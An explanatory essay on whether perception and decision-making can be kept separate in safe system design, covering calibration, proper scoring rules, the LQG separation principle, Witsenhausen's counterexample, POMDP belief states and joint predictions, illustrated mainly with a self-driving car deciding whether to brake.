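# Can perception be kept separate from decision-making in safe AI design?

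## What does it mean for a perception system to report and not decide?

In engineering, perception means turning sensor readings or other evidence into statements about the world, such as that someone is standing in the road or that a tumour is malignant. Decision-making means choosing an action based on those statements. People do both at once and seldom notice the boundary, but a common principle of safe design assigns them to separate systems. The perception system estimates how probable the relevant states of the world are and reports those probabilities to the decision system. The decision system, which may be a program or a person, holds the information about how bad each kind of mistake would be and picks the action. When the statements concern the future, or rest on general evidence rather than sensors, the reporting part is usually called a predictor.

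The idea of reporting without deciding predates machine perception. The meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck was expressing rain forecasts as percentages by 1920. The manual for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, makes the same division. Its section *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* splits classification into a statistical problem (what is the chance of rain tomorrow?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). For self-driving cars, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, made it a design rule that the perception layer should pass its uncertainty forward instead of making a hard decision at its output.

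It is easier to draw perception and decision-making as two boxes joined by an arrow than to say under which conditions they are actually separate.

### A shape between two vans

Suppose a car's camera picks up a shape between two parked vans on a city street at dusk. It may be a bin or a pedestrian about to cross. The perception system assigns probability p to the shape being a pedestrian. The decision system can brake hard or carry on.

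Let a needless stop cost C(false alarm), let a failure to brake for a real pedestrian cost C(miss), and let the correct choices cost nothing. Braking is a mistake only if nobody is there, which has probability 1 − p. Carrying on is a mistake only if somebody is. So:

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

expected cost of carrying on = p × C(miss)

Braking is at least as cheap when the upper line does not exceed the lower one. Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

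brake when p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The quantity on the right is the threshold. Elkan (2001) derived it in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that it may therefore be best to act as if one thing were true even when something else is more probable.

If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a missed pedestrian has a loss of 1,000, the threshold for stopping is a pedestrian probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The resulting losses are as follows.

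| Probability of a pedestrian | Expected cost of braking | Expected cost of carrying on | Cheaper action | Label at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.1 | carry on | "no pedestrian" |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 20 | brake | "no pedestrian" |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 400 | brake | "no pedestrian" |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 600 | brake | "pedestrian" |

At a probability of 0.02 the shape is almost certainly a bin, but the expected harm from carrying on is still about twenty times that from braking. A perception system that reports only labels leaves this out. The top three rows all read "no pedestrian", although the top one calls for a different action from the two beneath it. A decision system that receives only the label cannot tell them apart, however well it is designed. Scikit-learn hard-codes the same 0.5 cut-off into its labels for two-class problems, with a warning that it suits few real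 uses. In the manual's insurance example, the best cut-off is around 0.02.

If an engineer lowered the cut-off inside the perception system to 0.001, the labels would be right for this car and this manoeuvre. But the system would then be deciding rather than reporting, because the ratio of 1 to 1,000 would be built into its output.

Even correct choices usually have some cost, so Elkan's general formula uses the extra cost of a false alarm over rightly carrying on, and the extra cost of a miss over rightly stopping. If a hard stop costs 1 even when the pedestrian is real, the car's threshold barely moves, from 1/1,001 to 1/1,000. In other applications, the costs vary from case to case and the threshold moves much further. In Elkan's credit-card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase, loses $20 in annoyance by refusing a legitimate one, loses the whole sum by approving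 a fraud, and earns 2 per cent of the sum by approving a legitimate purchase. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud reaches about 16 per cent, and a $1,000 purchase once it reaches about 4 per cent. If the chance of fraud is 10 per cent, the bank should approve the smaller purchase and refuse the larger, so no label fixed in advance could be right for both.

### What the number has to mean

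All of this assumes that p can be trusted. A perception system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of the events to which it gives 10 per cent happens. In symbols, P(event | report = s) = s for every reported value s. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints Hallenbeck's record of 123 rain forecasts, an early example of comparing stated probabilities with frequencies.

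| Forecast chance of rain | Forecasts | Times it rained | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19% | 22 | 4 | 18% |
| 20–29% | 31 | 7 | 23% |
| 30–39% | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 40–49% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 50–59% | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| 60–69% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 70–79% | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 80% and over | 2 | 2 | 100% |

Hallenbeck's forecasts were well calibrated between 20 and 39 per cent but roughly ten points too low above that. Calibration can only be checked over many forecasts, and the car needs a very large number. Ten thousand reports of 0.001 should contain about ten pedestrians, but chance alone would often make it seven or thirteen. A system whose reports of 0.001 came true at a rate of 0.0013 would produce similar counts. The reports that the braking decision depends on are therefore among the hardest to verify.

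The threshold rule needs no adjustment when the report is calibrated. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision system with only a calibrated report to go on does best to treat it as the true probability. This is because the event happens in a fraction s of all the occasions that share the report s, so the expected costs worked out above hold for that group.

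The harm miscalibration does depends on where the error falls relative to the decision threshold. In *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (2017), Davey interviews Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, who warns that a car might make a fatal decision if it puts the chance of a neighbouring car cutting in at 0.01 when the true chance is 0.1. By the threshold rule, that error changes the decision only if a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the car would brake either way, but it would not brake if the system made the smaller error of putting a 0.002 chance at 0.0005.

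Engineers with poor probabilities can leave them uncorrected and search for the threshold that works best in practice. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, simple programs that treat each piece of evidence as independent, because their probabilities are too extreme but tend to rank cases in the right order. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, note that such a search is in effect a form of recalibration. It is a worse option than recalibrating the probabilities themselves, because engineers must repeat the search whenever the relative harm of different errors changes. Recalibrating the probabilities once works however those harms change, as Silva Filho and colleagues stress. A decision system tuned to one detector's miscalibrated probabilities will also misbehave when that detector is replaced, which undermines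 the benefit of keeping the two parts separate.

### Grading reports so that honesty pays

A report can be calibrated without being useful. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said "30 per cent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have helped anyone tell the rainy occasions from the dry ones. Similarly, a perception system that always reported the average frequency of pedestrians would not indicate when one was present.

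Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was troubled by how grading affected forecasters. Under the usual schemes, a forecaster could score better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by stating what he thought. Brier proposed a penalty calculated by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), adding up the squares over the possible outcomes, and averaging over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. The ten actual forecasts scored 0.19, whereas a constant forecast of 30 per cent would have scored 0.42.

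A little algebra explains why nobody can expect to gain by gaming this penalty. Count one outcome only, which halves the score and alters nothing else. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on what the forecaster states. The other term is zero when q equals p, so the forecaster does best by stating their actual belief. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it strictly proper when the actual belief is the only statement that achieves the best expected score.

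Many natural-looking penalties are not minimized by stating the true probability. One example is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If the true probability is p and the stated probability is q, the expected penalty is p + q(1 − 2p), which is smallest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A pedestrian detector trained on that penalty would learn to report a 0.02 chance of a pedestrian as 0, and the car would not brake.

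Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is the most common measure, and it has a related fault. Flores and colleagues show that grading by accuracy is equivalent to scoring decisions with both kinds of error treated as equally bad, so that running someone over counts the same as stopping needlessly. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of the three, more than half of the papers used accuracy to evaluate classifiers. Fewer than 15 per cent used the Brier score.

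Requiring a proper rule still leaves a choice of which one to use. The other common one, the logarithmic score, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one detector reports 0.001 when the true probability is 0.02, and another reports 0.481 when it is 0.5. The Brier penalty is the same for both errors, but the logarithmic penalty is more than fifty times as large for the error near zero, which is the one that matters for this car. A perfect forecaster would come first under either rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and every real detector is imperfect.

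### Classification as a premature decision

The best-known statement of the case against labels comes from the biostatistician Frank Harrell. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) he argues that to classify is already to decide. A classifier combines a prediction with a judgement about the costs of error, and so "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions". The people who will use the result differ in what they stand to lose, yet a label treats them all as having the same stakes, namely those implied by the cut-off. Harrell wants a probability of rain because he wants to make the trade-off about the umbrella himself. (The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had made a parallel case about scientists, whose business on his view is to assign probabilities and go no further.)

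Harrell rejects physicians' common objection that they need a yes-or-no answer because they must eventually treat or not treat. When the probability of disease is middling, it is often best to postpone the decision and order another test. Many treatments are also revocable, so a doctor can start a drug at a low dose and adjust it later. If a case does require a binary choice, the doctor should make it at the bedside, where all the stakes are known, and not in a data analysis done beforehand. The car has a similar middle option, since it can lift off the accelerator and look again.

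Harrell also objects to scoring models by classification accuracy. In *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017), he simulates 400 subjects whose age and sex both strongly affect the outcome, then fits models with and without each variable. The model that ignores sex gets the most labels right, so selecting by accuracy would discard a real cause. In a perception system, the discarded variable might be the one that distinguishes a pedestrian from a bin.

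Harrell allows an exception: a system can report just a label when there is very little noise, the question has one right answer, and a repeated measurement would give nearly the same result. His example is optical character recognition, where the letter is either an A or not, and the user may have no time for close calls. He also includes visual pattern recognition in general, which might cover a pedestrian detector in good light at ten metres. But he requires the evidence to give every case a probability near 1 for one of the outcomes, and how near it must be depends on the consequences of an error. For reading a letter, 0.99 is ample. For a car, a 0.99 probability that the road is clear leaves a 0.01 chance of a pedestrian, which is ten times the threshold for braking. So the builder of a perception system cannot tell whether the exception applies without knowing something about the decisions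 others will base on its output, although the principle was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### What the separation promises

The most obvious benefit is that different decisions can use the same probability. A probability of 0.001 calls for braking, and the same estimate can be used to decide whether to swerve. If a needless swerve is assigned a loss of 200, because it may put the car into the next lane, the threshold for swerving rather than carrying on is 200/1,200, or about 0.17, and no retraining is needed. Engineers can also correct a probability, but not a bare label, for a place where the event is rarer or more common. Elkan proved a formula for this correction, which holds provided that the cases of each kind look the same as before. Under that formula, a report of 0.02, calibrated for streets where a pedestrian is ahead 1 per cent of the time, becomes about 0.002 on a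 road where the figure is 0.1 per cent.

Keeping perception separate also lets engineers test it on its own. They can run the system on recorded scenes and compare its reports with what was there, without putting a car on the road. McAllister and colleagues say most developers build cars from modules because modules are easier to validate. They also warn that each component can meet its own tolerances while the errors accumulate across components and cause a disaster.

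A defined report also helps investigators locate the fault after an accident. McAllister and colleagues cite the first death involving an assisted driving system, in which the perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and passed the error on to motion planning. If the report put the chance of an obstacle at practically zero, investigators will look for the fault in perception. If it put the chance at 0.02 and the car drove on, the fault lies in the penalties assigned to the possible outcomes or in the rule that applied them.

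The last promise is that the perception system has no incentive to shade its report. This promise is fragile because a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only when nothing else counts toward the system's grade. Suppose the developers grade the detector by the Brier score but also penalize it slightly for every hard stop, to make the ride more comfortable. Reporting just under 0.001 to avoid a stop, when the evidence supports 0.02, adds less than 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty. If the penalty for stopping is larger than that, the false report lowers the detector's total expected penalty.

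### Three meanings of "separate"

The claim that perception and decision are separate can mean any of three things, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

The weakest claim is that perception and decision-making are separate modules. The perception module passes a defined report to the decision module, and an engineer could in principle replace either without changing the other.

A stronger form of separation is to train the perception system only on the truth about the scene, never on the quality of the driving. McAllister and colleagues want hard decisions kept out of perception, but they don't want this degree of separation. They observe that a perception system trained in isolation may learn to outline clouds as carefully as the vehicle immediately ahead, because nothing in its training marks the vehicle as more important. They suggest training the components individually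 and then adjusting them together on the final task, while still grading each on its own job, which keeps the modules separate but gives up separate training.

The third claim is that perception and decision have separate causal influence. This is true if the decision system's choices affect what happens next and the report has no effect on the event it describes. The claim holds well enough when the question is whether the shape is a person, since the report can't change what the shape is. It fails when the question is whether she will step into the road. She is watching the car, the car slows because of the report, and she crosses because the car has slowed. McAllister and colleagues raise the same objection to the standard design, which treats the surrounding traffic as if it would develop the same way whatever the car did, although at a merge or a four-way stop each driver waits to see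 what the others do. And if a fixed rule turns every report above 0.001 into a hard stop, without any further weighing, reporting 0.002 is nearly the same as braking.

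## When can perception and decision be designed separately without loss?

In one class of control theory problems, engineers can design perception and decision independently, join them, and get the best possible performance. This result is called the separation principle. It grew out of work in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when engineers began using computers to find optimal controllers. Bernhardsson and Åström list the space programme and aircraft design among the applications in *Control System Design*.

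The basic version assumes that the system is linear, so doubling a push doubles its effect. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, meaning that random disturbances and measurement errors follow the bell curve, and that the cost is quadratic, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. This is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, problem. The best perception system for it is a Kalman filter, which combines all the readings so far into an estimate x̂ of the state of the world. The best decision system is a regulator, which multiplies the estimate by a gain, u = −K x̂, exactly as it would if x̂ were the true state.

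### Why the two designs fit together

Take a car that wanders about the centre of its lane. Let x be its offset from the centre, u the steering correction, w a gust of wind, y the camera's reading of the offset, and v the error in that reading. Then:

next x = a·x + b·u + w

y = x + v

The cost is x² + r·u², added up over the trip, where r sets the price of steering.

Suppose that one correction remains, that a, b and r all equal 1, and that no gust follows. The estimate is x̂, and its error has variance Σ. The expected cost of a correction u is

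E[(x + u)² + u²] = (x̂ + u)² + u² + Σ

The last term does not contain u, so the best correction is −x̂/2. For an estimate of 0.4 metres, this is −0.2 metres. Increasing the standard deviation of the error from 0.3 to 0.6 metres raises the expected cost from 0.17 to 0.44 but does not change the best correction.

This step depends on the cost being quadratic. With most other costs, the uncertainty would affect the action as well as the expected cost. For example, if lorries were coming the other way a metre to the left, a car with an uncertain estimate should keep further to the right than a car with a precise one, even if x̂ were the same for both.

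When many corrections remain, the engineer works backwards from the end of the trip. Because the system is linear, the remaining cost always has the form P·x² plus a constant, and the best correction is −K x̂ with K = abP/(r + b²P). The gain K depends on the costs and on how the car moves, but not on how good the camera is.

The Kalman filter makes a prediction and then corrects it:

prediction = a·x̂ + b·u

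new estimate = prediction + L × (reading − prediction)

The weight L is S/(S + V), where S is the variance of the prediction error and V is the variance of the camera's error. If both are 0.09, the filter moves halfway from the prediction to the reading, and the error variance falls to 0.045. L depends on the noise and on how the car moves, but not on the costs.

Gaussian noise matters only for this part of the design, because it lets such a simple recursion give the exact average of x given the readings. With other noise, that average is usually harder to compute, but the regulator stays the same. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, note that the separation holds without the Gaussian assumption for linear systems and measurements in discrete time.

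One gap remains. The constants that dropped out of the regulator's calculation contain the error variances of all the later estimates. If steering could reduce those variances, the best correction would have to take that into account. In the linear problem it can't, because the error in the next prediction is

a·(x − x̂) + w

The term b·u moves the car and the prediction by the same amount, so it cancels out of the prediction error. The filter is therefore equally accurate however the car steers.

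Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, found that early proofs often assumed without argument that the choice of control rule can't extract extra information from the readings. In continuous time this assumption needs an argument, because a nonlinear rule makes the readings non-Gaussian and might, as far as those proofs showed, extract more information from them. Any delay between reading and acting removes this problem, so it doesn't arise in discrete time. For continuous time, Georgiou and Lindquist allow only control rules under which the feedback equations have exactly one solution for every possible run of the noise. They prove the separation principle for these rules, even when the noise arrives in sudden jumps.

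### Optimal together and still fragile

The steering cancels only if the filter has the right value of b. Suppose the car really responds m times as strongly as the model predicts. The prediction error then becomes

a·(x − x̂) + (m − 1)·b·u + w

Now every correction adds to the perception error, and the perception error leads to further corrections.

The regulator alone tolerates such a mismatch well if it receives the exact state. In the standard set-up, the system stays stable whenever the true response is at least half the modelled strength, as Bernhardsson and Åström record. According to the abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), there are no such guarantees when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

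Doyle's proof is a small example with two state variables, one control and one measurement. The loop can be stable only if

(m − 1) × d × f < 1

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Here q is the weight that the designer puts on errors in the state, and σ is the strength of the disturbances that the filter allows for. If both are 1, a response about 5.6 per cent stronger than the model's makes the loop unstable. If both are 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. The filter and the regulator are still the optimal pair for the system as modelled, but no real actuator matches its model that closely. Raising q and σ was also something engineers often did in the hope of improving a design.

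Doyle suggested making the filter deliberately less accurate by designing it for noise that the real system does not have. This may well be good engineering, but it gives up the separation, because the designer is adjusting the perception system to suit the behaviour of the whole loop and accepting worse estimates as a result. Testing each part against its own specification would not have revealed the problem, since both parts in Doyle's example meet theirs perfectly. Engineers need a bound on how perception errors behave inside the loop.

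### Actions that buy information

Even with a perfect model, the argument fails if actions affect how much the perception system can learn. Around 1960 the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum developed a theory of dual control, in which an action both steers the system and probes it.

A driver on a road that may be icy can find out by tapping the brakes. Let g be the unknown grip, and suppose that braking with force u slows the car by g·u plus some noise. If the noise and the driver's initial uncertainty about g both have variance 1, the variance that remains after braking is

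1 / (1 + u²)

Without a tap on the brakes, the uncertainty about g stays at 1. A tap of force 1 halves it, and a tap of force 3 cuts it to 0.1. Since g multiplies the force u, the system is no longer linear in its unknowns, and the cancellation from the lane example does not occur. A regulator that treated its current estimate of g as the truth would never tap the brakes just to learn more about g, because its calculation would include no uncertainty to reduce.

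Perception and decision can sometimes be designed separately without loss even when actions affect uncertainty. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) studied linear systems with quadratic costs and possibly nonlinear sensors. In a well-known theorem, they claimed that certainty equivalence, which means using the estimate as if it were the truth, is optimal for every choice of quadratic costs if and only if actions do not change the error variance. Derpich and Yüksel showed that the "only if" half is wrong. In their counterexample, the sensor gives no information at first and later reports only whether the state is positive or negative. A push in between changes how informative that report will be. But the report is most informative when the push is zero, which is also the best push for control, so gaining information never conflicts with control.

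In a more practical example from Derpich and Yüksel, a sensor is exact while the state stays within a certain band and noisy outside it. The optimal controller never lets the state leave the band, so the separation holds, although a violent enough action would break it. They conclude that it is enough for the estimation error to stay the same across a set of policies that includes the optimal one and the certainty-equivalent one, even if other actions would change it. A safety engineer may find this reassuring, but perception and decision-making components that work together perfectly in ordinary driving may stop doing so during an emergency manoeuvre, when the car skids and the camera blurs.

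### One controller's action as another's evidence

The separation principle also assumes that every action is based on the same data and that data, once available, are never lost. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, called this the classical information pattern and gave a problem that lacks it. Although the problem is linear, Gaussian and quadratic, a nonlinear decision rule outperforms every linear one.

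A quantity x starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Controller A measures x exactly and may shift it, which adds a penalty of 0.01 times the square of the shift. Controller B then receives a reading of the shifted value, with noise of variance 1, and must match the shifted value as closely as possible. B's action carries no penalty, but the square of the remaining error is added to the pair's total penalty. A and B can agree on their rules beforehand but cannot talk once x is drawn.

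If A does nothing, B's best estimate has an expected squared error of 100/101, or about 0.99. If A shifts x all the way to zero, B has nothing left to estimate, but A's penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The best pair of linear rules gives a total of 0.99, practically the same as doing nothing. Witsenhausen had A shift every positive value to +10 and every negative value to −10. The average squared shift is about 40, so A's penalty is about 0.40. B can almost always tell +10 from −10 despite the noise, so B's error adds practically nothing, and the total falls by more than half.

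A's shifts give B information by moving x to values that B can identify, though they do not bring x any closer to zero on average. Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists, though he could not find it, and noted that moving x to one of several levels works better than using two. According to *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010), Mitter and Sahai later showed that rules of this kind can outperform linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor.

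Doyle objected that the problem may be artificially hard, since real engineers can usually connect two controllers by a wire. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) shows that if the wire has any finite capacity, there are still versions of the problem in which signalling through the system beats linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor. The difficulty disappears if the connection is perfect and extremely fast. It also disappears if performance is measured by an induced norm, which is the worst ratio of output to input, instead of by average cost. Rotkowitz (2006), in *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample*, found that linear rules are then optimal.

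Signalling of this kind can also be deliberate and useful. *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel* (Chen and Gündüz, 2026) describes a leader and a follower that jointly steer a system to a target known only to the leader. The leader adds a small signal to its ordinary control inputs, and the follower recovers the target from how the system moves, much as other drivers at a four-way stop can tell that a driver who edges forward intends to go. The signal disturbs the control, so the leader must balance this disturbance against the benefit of a better-informed partner. In simulations, the pair performs nearly as well as is possible with an open line between them.

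Witsenhausen's example of a controller with limited memory may be the most relevant to a system with separate perception and decision parts. A decision system that keeps only the latest report lacks information it had earlier, just as B lacks information that A had. It may then do better by leaving the world in a state that will be easy to read later. A designer who considers only how actions steer the world will miss this.

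### Passing on the whole belief state

The LQG problem is a special case of a much more general separation, which does not need linear systems, Gaussian noise or quadratic costs. The general setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision system cannot directly observe the state s of the world. Each action a has a cost that depends on the state, may change the state, and leads to an observation o that gives some evidence about the state. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces the idea to work by Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied these techniques from operations research to how an artificial agent should choose its actions.

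Let b(s) be the probability of state s given every action and observation so far. The full set of these probabilities is the belief state. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new one:

new b(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The only information from the past that a decision system needs to choose optimally is the belief state b. The expected immediate cost of an action a is the sum of b(s) × cost(s, a) over the states s, which depends on the past only through b. The probability of each observation after that action, and the belief state that follows each observation, also depend only on b and a. So if two histories lead to the same belief state, any plan has the same expected cost after either one, and the decision system gains nothing from finding out which occurred.

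The update formula has no term for how good or bad outcomes are, so an engineer can build the perception system without knowing what its reports will be used for, and a decision system that receives the full belief state can still choose optimally. This holds when the model is correct, the state description includes everything about the present that bears on the future, and a single decision-maker has access to all the evidence. Wrong probabilities in the model, like poor calibration, will lead to wrong actions.

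In the LQG problem, the belief state is always a bell curve, which a mean and a variance describe completely. The engineer can compute how the variance will change before the trip begins, so only the mean provides new information during the trip, which is why a single estimate was enough. In other problems, the belief state can be enormous. If each of thirty shapes on a street may or may not be a person, there are more than a billion combinations, each with its own probability. Planning is also difficult. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman found in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the existing algorithms for computing optimal strategies were highly inefficient.

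Real perception systems therefore pass on a summary, and the theorem does not guarantee that a summary is enough. Witsenhausen observed that when communication is treated as a control problem, the information pattern is never classical, because at least two stations work from different data. A perception system that receives the whole image and a decision system that receives a short report are two such stations.

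### The tiger problem

A standard puzzle from Cassandra and colleagues shows what a single best estimate leaves out. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two closed doors, and a prize is behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also listen, losing 1 point each time, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

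After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After a second sound from the left, Bayes' rule gives 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

| Sounds heard, all from the left | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Best single guess | Value of opening the right-hand door |
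|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | none | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | left | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | left | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | left | +9.4 |

The second sound turns a bad bet into a good one without changing the best single guess, so reporting only "left" omits information the player needs, just as reporting only "no pedestrian" did for the car. The player can forget the individual sounds and keep only the probability, because three sounds from the left and one from the right, in any order, give the same probability, 0.97, as two from the left.

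Even when opening a door is a good bet, listening again may be better. Suppose the game ends once the player opens a door, and the player may also walk away with nothing. If each listen costs 1, the best plan is to listen until one side leads by three sounds and then open a door. This earns 5.2 on average after listening costs, compared with 4.0 for opening at a lead of two. If each listen costs 2, opening at a lead of two is better. If it costs 3, the player should walk away at once. In the usual version of the puzzle, a new round begins after each opening, so listening also delays the next prize. Opening at a lead of two is then better even if each listen costs only 1, earning about 1.08 per step compared with 0.98 for a lead of three.

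In all these versions the same sounds lead to the same probabilities, and the payoffs change only how much listening is best. So inference can be separated from choice, but when and where to look is itself a choice and belongs with the decision system. This choice doesn't arise in the LQG problem, because the readings arrive at fixed times and without penalty.

The decision system also needs the reliability of the next observation, which the belief state does not contain. If the player heard the tiger correctly 95 per cent of the time, a lead of two would be enough in the game that ends with one opening, even with a penalty of 1 for listening. An engineer who fits a better sensor must therefore update the decision system with the sensor's accuracy, or the system will keep making observations it no longer needs.

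The same applies when the car could slow down to look again at the shape between the vans. Slowing down takes a few seconds and may annoy the drivers behind, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the car has a camera that can turn and zoom, and the perception system aims it wherever uncertainty is greatest. The camera might then point at a distant billboard while the shape between the vans stays blurred. To aim it at whatever matters most for the driving, the perception system would need information about how bad different mistakes would be, which, under the principle, only the decision system should have.

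## What must a report contain for a decision system to act well on it?

The full belief state is usually too large to pass on, so engineers often report only one calibrated probability for each object, which is too little information for many decisions.

### Two pedestrians at 10 per cent

Two people stand at the kerb, each with a 10 per cent chance of stepping out. Swerving the car into the next lane is worthwhile if the chance that at least one steps out is above 15 per cent. That chance depends on how their movements are related.

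| How they move | Neither steps out | Exactly one | Both | At least one | Action at a threshold of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% | stay in lane |
| Independently | 81% | 18% | 1% | 19% | swerve |
| Never both | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% | swerve |

The two people might step out together because one is holding the other's hand, or they might never both step out because the gap in the railings admits one person at a time. Both reports of 10 per cent can be perfectly calibrated in every row, so recalibrating them will not settle whether to swerve. The decision system also needs the joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of outcomes. It can do without the joint distribution if engineers count the harm of driving on per person and the harm of swerving is the same whether or not anybody steps out. Then only the expected number of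 people in the road matters, and that is 0.2 in every row.

A decision system that receives only separate probabilities can work out only a range for the chance of a combined event. If thirty people each have a 1 per cent chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one does lies anywhere between 1 and 30 per cent, and would be 26 per cent if they acted independently. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) gives an example in which the range includes both a very good bet and a very bad one. An object drawn from a container is black with probability 0.7 and spherical with probability 0.6. A player who guesses "white sphere" wins 540 if right and loses 50 if wrong. These probabilities are consistent with all the white objects being spheres, which gives the guess an expected value of 127, and with none of them being spheres, which gives it an expected value of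 −50.

Engineers often fill the gap by assuming independence. The robot planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) treats the obstacles around it as independent of one another. A formula tested in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) treats both road users and successive moments as independent. If the chance of a collision is 10 per cent at each of six moments, the formula gives 47 per cent overall. But if a cyclist in the way at one moment is in the way at all six, the correct overall figure is 10 per cent.

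The alternative is to forecast whole scenes. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) describes how separate forecasts can put two cars in the same junction at the same time, and compares several ways of predicting the cars together. A perception system could report a sample of complete scenes, and the decision system could count those in which anybody steps out. The sample must be large if the threshold is low, since an event with a probability of 0.001 occurs in only about one in 1,000 scenes. The parts of a scene may still not fit together, because engineers may train such a model with a loss function that doesn't measure whether they do, as *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) notes.

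### Noise and ignorance

Separate probabilities also don't show whether uncertainty comes from noise in the world or ignorance about it. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) compares two models of a coin. In the first, each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. In the second, there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give a probability of 1/3 for tails on the next toss, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first and 1 in 3 under the second.

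The uncertainty in the first model is noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which more tosses will not reduce. In the second model it is ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which a single toss removes. A perception system might report a 0.02 chance that somebody will step out because one in fifty of the people who stand at that spot do so. Looking for longer may then gain little. But if the figure is 0.02 because the camera can't distinguish a bin from a person at dusk, slowing down for a second may reveal which it is. The choice between braking now and carrying on is the same in both cases, but a second look is more valuable in the second case.

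Ignorance also makes errors come in groups. If engineers never trained a detector on a new type of bin, it may misjudge every such bin on the street in the same way. Joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together, can therefore reveal ignorance that doesn't show in separate predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that predictions with the best possible logarithmic score on each individual outcome can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, but that minimizing the logarithmic score on joint predictions leads to good decisions. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for methods of estimating uncertainty, found clear differences among the methods once the researchers graded predictions of ten outcomes together.

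### Calibrated for which decisions?

When there are many possible outcomes, even calibration becomes hard to check. Suppose a predictor gives a hospital the probabilities of seven skin conditions for each patient. Full calibration, also called distribution calibration, requires the conditions to occur with the predicted frequencies among patients who receive the same list of probabilities. If the predictor rounds to the nearest 10 per cent, there are 8,008 possible lists. If it rounds to the nearest 1 per cent, there are about 1.7 billion, and hardly any two patients will share one.

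Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose asking for less. A hospital that can only treat or not treat has no use for most of the distinctions between those lists. They call a predictor decision calibrated, for a stated class of loss functions, if

average loss computed from the reports = average loss that actually occurs

for every loss function in the class and every decision rule that would be optimal under one of them. The left-hand side uses outcomes drawn from the reported probabilities, so the hospital can work it out before it learns what any patient had. Two guarantees follow. Acting as if the reports were true is at least as good, on average, as using a rule designed for any other loss function in the class, and the hospital can predict its average loss correctly.

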